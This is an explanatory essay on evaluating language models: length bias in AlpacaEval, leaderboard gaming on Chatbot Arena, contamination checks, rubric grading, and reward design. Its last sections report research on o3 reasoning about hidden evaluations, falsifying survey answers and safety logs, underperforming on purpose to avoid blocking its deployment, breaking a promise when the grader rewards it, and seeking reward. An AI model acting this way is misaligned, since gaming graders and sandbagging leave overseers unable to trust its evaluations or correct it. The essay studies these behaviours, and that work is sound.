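The problem is probably worse when a developer trains a model on the judge's own output. The maintainers thought this made little difference, but Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, cite later work that found an average advantage of about 24% when the same model had generated the training data and judged the result, and 3% to 9% when the two models came from the same family. Length control cannot remove this kind of advantage. In their own experiment, they used GPT-4o both to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and to judge it, and the Llama model's length-controlled win rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. They acknowledge that using GPT-4o in both roles complicates this result.

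### Is a longer answer really no better?

The regression in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* doesn't distinguish useful length from padding. If someone asks for the side effects of a medicine, an answer that lists six correct ones is more useful than an answer that lists two, but it is also longer, so the regression can remove credit for the four extra side effects as well as for padding. Dubois and colleagues assume that a reader wants to compare two models as if their answers were equally long, and they list this assumption among the limitations.

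Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, make the objection precise by splitting the win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, while information mass is the amount of information in an answer, which does depend on length. In their controlled experiments, length influenced the judge by changing the information mass, so some of what looks like bias may be a reasonable preference for more information. As an alternative, they compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This avoids having to predict how an answer of another length would have scored, but it still treats extra length as something to cancel out.

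Chatbot Arena's organisers found the same problem in human votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they added length and formatting to the regression behind their ratings, citing Dubois and colleagues for earlier use of the technique. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249 compared with 0.031 for lists. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The organisers warned that they could not rule out hidden factors that make answers both longer and better, as a worked explanation may do for a reasoning question. They hoped to test for this with randomized trials.

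Arena voters also reward length, yet removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval brought its ranking closer to the one based on their unadjusted votes. This is most likely because AlpacaEval had been giving length much more weight than the voters did. The result supports correcting that exaggerated preference, but it doesn't show that length should have no weight at all.

### A yardstick that developers also optimize

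Agreement with Chatbot Arena is useful only to the extent that the Arena's own rankings are reliable. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Arena comparisons covering 243 models. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

This is best-of-$n$ sampling applied to whole models instead of answers. If 27 versions were equally good and each measured rating had a random error of 10 points, the highest-rated version would appear about 20 points better than it was.

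The same companies also received more of the Arena's data, which is useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

The Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, argued that this did not answer the criticism, because a company can still use the scores to choose which version to release and leave the others unpublished.

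Dubois and colleagues made their AlpacaEval comparison in March 2024, a year before Llama 4, so Llama 4, the most extreme case, cannot have affected the 0.98 correlation. But Singh and colleagues' data starts in January 2024, and some of the practices they describe may already have been under way. The criticism is more serious for anyone who still cites 0.98 as proof that AlpacaEval tracks human judgment.

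### Correcting only what someone has named

The regression can take extra terms for other spurious features, which Dubois's slides present as a strength. A term for lists, for example, would work much like the one for length. But someone has to notice and measure a feature before the regression can discount it. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% for a system that gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt.

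Dubois and colleagues had not claimed that their method would prevent that. They say they tested it only on AlpacaEval, with simple English instructions and one judging prompt, and that they did not try to solve the other problems of LLM judges. Dubois was also cautious in September 2024, when he summed up the correction in his slides as "Seems to have worked… but may need an update(?)".

The paper also suggests applying the idea to the reward models in RLHF. Other researchers later developed a related method, post-hoc reward calibration. It estimates the average reward for answers of about the same length, then subtracts this from each answer's reward, with no new data or training. Across 33 reward models, it raised scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, by an average of 3.11 points. Language models trained on the corrected rewards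 also got higher length-controlled win rates. This second result is weaker evidence, because a score that discounts length will tend to favour training that does the same.

### AlpacaEval in 2026

AlpacaEval is no longer a current ranking of the best models. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the official leaderboard last changed on 27 December 2024 and has no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the 2026 shutdown of the GPT-4 Turbo version that served as judge and baseline. The baseline's old answers are still usable, but the original judge can no longer be used to evaluate new models through OpenAI's public service.

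Researchers who fine-tune small models still use the test. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the length-controlled win rate as its main measure. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 21.6% for a new training method and 16.4% for an older one, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Readers can use such numbers to compare methods within one paper, but not to compare them with the old leaderboard or with a paper that used another judge. The 0.98 correlation was measured with the original judge and baseline, so it does not carry over to other setups.

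The regression may outlast AlpacaEval. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies it to translations, where the corrected score stays within one or two points of the ordinary win rate. Arena-Hard-v2, a newer automatic test, has a built-in length control. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), turning it on lowered one model's score on hard prompts from 20.4 to 17.3, although the answers and the judge's verdicts were the same.

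## 2024 to 2026: what better evaluation can and cannot fix

Length control removed one shortcut that Dubois and his co-authors already knew about. In 2024 he taught the wider problem of evaluation in two Stanford courses, CS224N and CS229, and in a September talk for CIS 7000, a course on language models.

Dubois's advice starts with the purpose of the measurement. In the CS224N slides, he wants a training signal to be very fast and very cheap, with "No shortcut". A model is optimized against the signal throughout training, so it will learn any shortcut the signal allows. His example for the CS229 class was answer length. In Coconote's transcript, he blames RLHF for ChatGPT's annoyingly long replies.

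A company deciding whether to release a product needs an absolute measure of performance on its own task, because beating a rival doesn't show that either model is good enough. An academic benchmark has to be standardised and reproducible, and in the CIS 7000 slides Dubois adds "robust to gamification". Reproducibility conflicts with that last requirement, because publishing the questions and answers so that anyone can reproduce a result also lets anyone train on them.

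### Leaked questions and worn-out tests

Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally because developers train on much of the internet. Dubois considers it mainly a problem for academics because, unlike companies, they don't know what the models were trained on.

Outsiders can test whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. One method checks whether the model assigns them a suspiciously high probability, though Dubois adds in brackets, "what is too high?" A cleverer method uses the order of the questions. Most benchmarks are published online in a fixed but arbitrary order, so if a model has never seen the file, that order is no more likely than any other to come out as the most probable. If a researcher compares the published order with 99 random shuffles, it has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first for such a model.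 If it does rank first, the model was probably trained on the file.

This check misses a model that learned the questions from a reshuffled or reworded copy. It also relies on the probabilities a model assigns to text, and Dubois told the same class that these probabilities stop being meaningful after PPO. The check is therefore probably least reliable on finished assistants, which are the models people most want to compare.

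Dubois also lists two ways to prevent the problem. One is a private test set, which limits how often developers can see the questions. But outsiders can't fully reproduce the results, and a developer allowed to submit many versions can still pick a lucky one, as companies did on Chatbot Arena. The other is a dynamic test set, which keeps changing its questions so that there is no fixed set to memorise. However, this makes scores from different months harder to compare because they are based on different questions.

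Dubois also recommends changing the questions when a test saturates, meaning that models reach "human-level" scores so quickly that the test no longer separates them. Shortly before his CIS 7000 talk, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, replaced several tests on its leaderboard. It replaced GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, with high-school problems, and a set of school science questions with GPQA, whose questions are hard for non-experts even with web access.

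A test can mislead even if it hasn't been leaked or overused. Dubois's example in CS229 is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on one organisation's version and 48.8% on another's. Evaluators can ask the model for a letter or compare the probabilities it assigns to each full answer. Both methods are reasonable, but the choice between them can change a score by more than the difference between two models.

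Researchers also keep using measures they know to be poor. In 2019 and 2020, 82% of machine-translation papers reported only BLEU, although many available metrics agreed better with human judgement. BLEU scores word overlap, so it has the same weakness that made "Heck no!" score higher than "Yup." Dubois blames the incentive to compare new results with old ones. A researcher who switches to a better metric alone gets a more accurate score but can't compare it with earlier results.

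Dubois's last piece of advice to the CS224N class was to read what the model writes: "Don't just rely on numbers!" Reading catches faults that nobody thought to measure, but it can easily miss rare ones. Someone who reads 20 answers has an 88% chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in ten, but only an 18% chance if it affects one in a hundred. The reader also has to know enough to recognise the fault.

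### RubricEval: an expert sets the standard, a model applies it

Dubois's next evaluation project, *RubricEval*, a code repository from late 2024, tried to make better use of expert readers' scarce time. An ordinary LLM judge decides both what makes an answer good and whether a particular answer qualifies. In *RubricEval*, an expert sets the criteria, and the model only judges whether an answer meets them. The stated concern is that a judge without such guidance "may latch onto superficial features".

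The expert's standard is a table written for one prompt. If the prompt asks for the most efficient Python function that tests whether a number is prime, the rows might be clarification, correctness and efficiency, and the columns excellent, fair and poor. To earn "excellent" for clarification, an answer has to ask whether the test must be exact and what range of numbers it should handle. A function that recognises most primes but fails on 0, 1 and negative numbers gets "fair" for correctness. The judge then scores each row and explains the score.

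The table has to be written only once, and a model can then use it to grade any number of answers. The developers thought 50 to 100 good prompts would probably be enough to evaluate a model well.

In the CIS 7000 talk, Dubois showed a pilot on hard machine-learning questions that used four kinds of expert guide: a checklist, a model solution, a list of errors with deductions, and a full rubric. Under the heading "Preliminary results", he reported a significant improvement regardless of which model did the grading. The project seems to have stopped at about that stage, and no paper appears to have followed. The repository describes a benchmark of 391 prompts, but it has no release and only an ellipsis where the human evaluation data should be.

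Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) have since found support for the basic idea. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, they found that grading with a single rubric cut a model's error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with their baseline automatic graders. Their best version did as well as a small pilot group of non-expert human graders.

Getting experts to write the rubrics is the hard part. *RubricEval* suggests having a model draft the table for an expert to correct, but also allows the model to do every step alone. Leaving out the expert would give up the method's main advantage. In *Learning to Judge* (2026), models wrote sensible criteria and applied them consistently, but their scoring became less reliable on factual and knowledge-heavy tasks. *RubricEval* was intended for law, medicine and finance, where such tasks are common.

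A model can also game a rubric. If it were trained on the prime-number table, it would learn to ask about exactness and range even when the user had already given both.

### Every test is a recipe for training data

By the May 2026 interview, which thetranscriptdesk published in edited form, Dubois saw a problem that secrecy cannot solve, because evaluation and reinforcement learning now use essentially the same method. Someone writes tasks, a model attempts them, and a grader scores the attempts. Anyone who builds an evaluation has therefore also built a way to produce training data, and developers will optimise for it.

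Even a team that doesn't target a particular test will improve on it by training on the same type of task, because skills carry over. The score soon gets too high to be informative. In slides for a course on RLHF, Lambert similarly describes popular benchmarks as mirroring the training goals of their era.

A test can go stale without being gamed. If training on similar tasks made the model better at the work, the evaluation served its purpose and can be retired. But if the model learned the grader's quirks instead, users get nothing from the higher score. Scores rise the same way in both cases, so telling them apart requires a measurement that did not guide the training.

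Dubois gives an example of how a real skill, following instructions, can differ from what users want. People tell him that OpenAI's models are excellent when told exactly what to do but weaker when they have to infer it. If a user mistypes the name of a file they want changed, a person would notice the mistake, but a model that follows instructions very literally may edit the wrong file and would still get full marks on a test of literal obedience.

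Independent measurement is also getting harder to find. Models now outperform most people in some specialised fields, so fewer people can grade them. Computer security is an exception, because a tester can try a reported vulnerability and see whether it works. Programming benefits from developers who use the product themselves every day, but Dubois says he would struggle to know what to change in a model's legal work. In his experience, quality depends on how many people care about the final output and scrutinise it. He told students something similar in 2024.

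He also thinks the field invests too little in measurement. Researchers accepted about four years ago that data was critical, but they don't yet see evaluation the same way, because most people assume that improving a model means training it more. He considers being able to quantify an improvement at least as important as the improvement itself.

Dubois was asked about world models, which imitate an environment so that an AI can practise in it. He warned that the field tends to keep optimising for something simulated after it has stopped being useful, more or less out of habit. He also said that some training will always have to happen in the real world. He was thinking mostly of robotics, which he doesn't work on.

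The warning applies to his own research too. In AlpacaFarm, scores from a single consistent judge did not show the decline that human graders saw. He later helped write ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate an AI agent's software tools so that researchers can safely look for dangerous behaviour. According to Dubois's slides, more than 70% of the risks it found were true and realistic. That is good enough for finding problems to investigate, but an agent trained to avoid everything ToolEmu flagged would learn partly from false or unrealistic failures.

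### Does reinforcement learning cure invented citations?

Dubois also traces hallucination, where a model states something false as if it knew it, to a reward that encourages the wrong thing. He credits the argument to John Schulman, who co-wrote the PPO paper. Suppose a person writes an example answer about monopsony, a market with a single buyer, and cites a real book. If the language model never saw that book in its earlier training, imitating the answer teaches it only that a plausible-looking reference belongs there, so even a correct example can train it to make things up.

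Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself. A reference it invents is very unlikely to be right, so Dubois expects the grader to penalise it and the model to invent references less often. He told Matt Turck, thetranscriptdesk's interviewer, that a robust reinforcement-learning process should prevent hallucinations from happening often.

Whether it does depends on the scoring. Say a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains from guessing whenever

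$$p-c\,(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, whenever}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. If it loses 4 points, the threshold is 80%. With no penalty, guessing always raises the expected score. The yes-or-no rewards common in maths and coding carry no such penalty if the grader gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model is then occasionally rewarded for guessing a citation that has a 1% chance of being right, but never for admitting that it doesn't know.

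The grader also has to detect the mistake. A program can check a sum, but a model judge that has no information about the book may accept the mistake as easily as the model it is grading.

### One judge as teacher and examiner

Dubois is nonetheless very confident in model judges. He calls them critical and says a large part of his team works on them. He describes a self-reinforcing loop in which better models become better teachers for other models, and the same logic applies to evaluation.

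There is a good argument for using models as graders. Dubois pointed out to the CS229 class that judging is often easier than doing, since he can tell which of two books is better without being able to write either. A model may likewise be able to grade work it could not have produced. And if human experts are running short, it's hard to see what else could grade at scale.

The loop fails when the judge used for training and the judge used for testing make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 answers contain invented citations and a judge misses 30% of them. Training against that judge removes the 700 it catches. If the same judge then tests the finished model, it misses the remaining 300 again, and the problem appears to be gone. A different judge that also misses 30%, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, would catch about 210 of them. Real training would probably do worse,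 because it also rewards the model for producing more of whatever the judge misses.

Dubois was more guarded in 2024. The CIS 7000 slides list "Trust" and "Lack control" among the drawbacks of LLM judges, and the CS224N slides add that the judges' preferences probably represent only a small subgroup of people. The same slides call judges' bias towards their own answers surprisingly small, but that finding didn't come from models trained against the judge.

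Using a different company's model as the judge should help, though models trained on much the same internet data may make the same mistakes. Checking the judge against human grades on a sample of answers, as Dubois and his colleagues did for AlpacaEval, offers stronger protection. In expert fields, those grades again have to come from experts, who are the hardest graders to find.

### Models that reason about the grader

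In the cases so far, training pushes a passive model towards whatever scores well. Two 2026 posts on OpenAI's alignment blog examine models that reason about how they are graded. Dubois did not co-write either post, although his team helped build o3, the reasoning model that both studied. He did not raise the subject in the May interview and does not appear to have responded publicly to such concerns.

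In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards or oversight outside the scenario given to the model. In one task, where the model had an incentive to falsify a survey, its written reasoning raised the possibility that a "hidden evaluation" would compare its answers.

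In tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of runs in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though none of the training tasks were alignment tests. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased on ordinary engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since metagaming rose even in a task where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

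Later training had mixed effects. In a task that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% by release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave for good reasons or had just stopped writing such thoughts down. In another task, the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to underperform. Metagaming rose in that task from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

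Thinking about a grader is not the same as obeying it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for obedience by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then counted how often each copy used the style:

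$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate when the grader likes it}-\text{rate when the grader dislikes it}$$

If the copies used the style 80% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would score about zero, and one that sided with the user would score below zero.

Across checkpoints of an o3 training run, again without safety training, the gap tended to grow. The differences between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero, so the model had not just become more obedient in general. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool and then could not finish the task without it. At the late checkpoint, the model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise far more than they had early in training.

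The method passed a check on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit its rewards. That model's gap on one coding style was 86 points, while the unmodified version already had a gap of 33. But the o3 results come from unfinished checkpoints, so they don't show how strongly the released model sought reward.

Most of the remedies in Dubois's lectures don't work against this kind of behaviour. Fresh or secret questions don't help if the model can tell it is being graded, and reading its answers shows only how it behaves while it expects to be graded. A better judge would reward fewer bad answers, but Højmark and colleagues point out that even training with a perfect grader could produce a model that behaves differently once nobody is grading. They recommend examining checkpoints during training as well as the finished model, because training against misbehaviour may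 only teach a reward-seeking model more about what the grader rewards.
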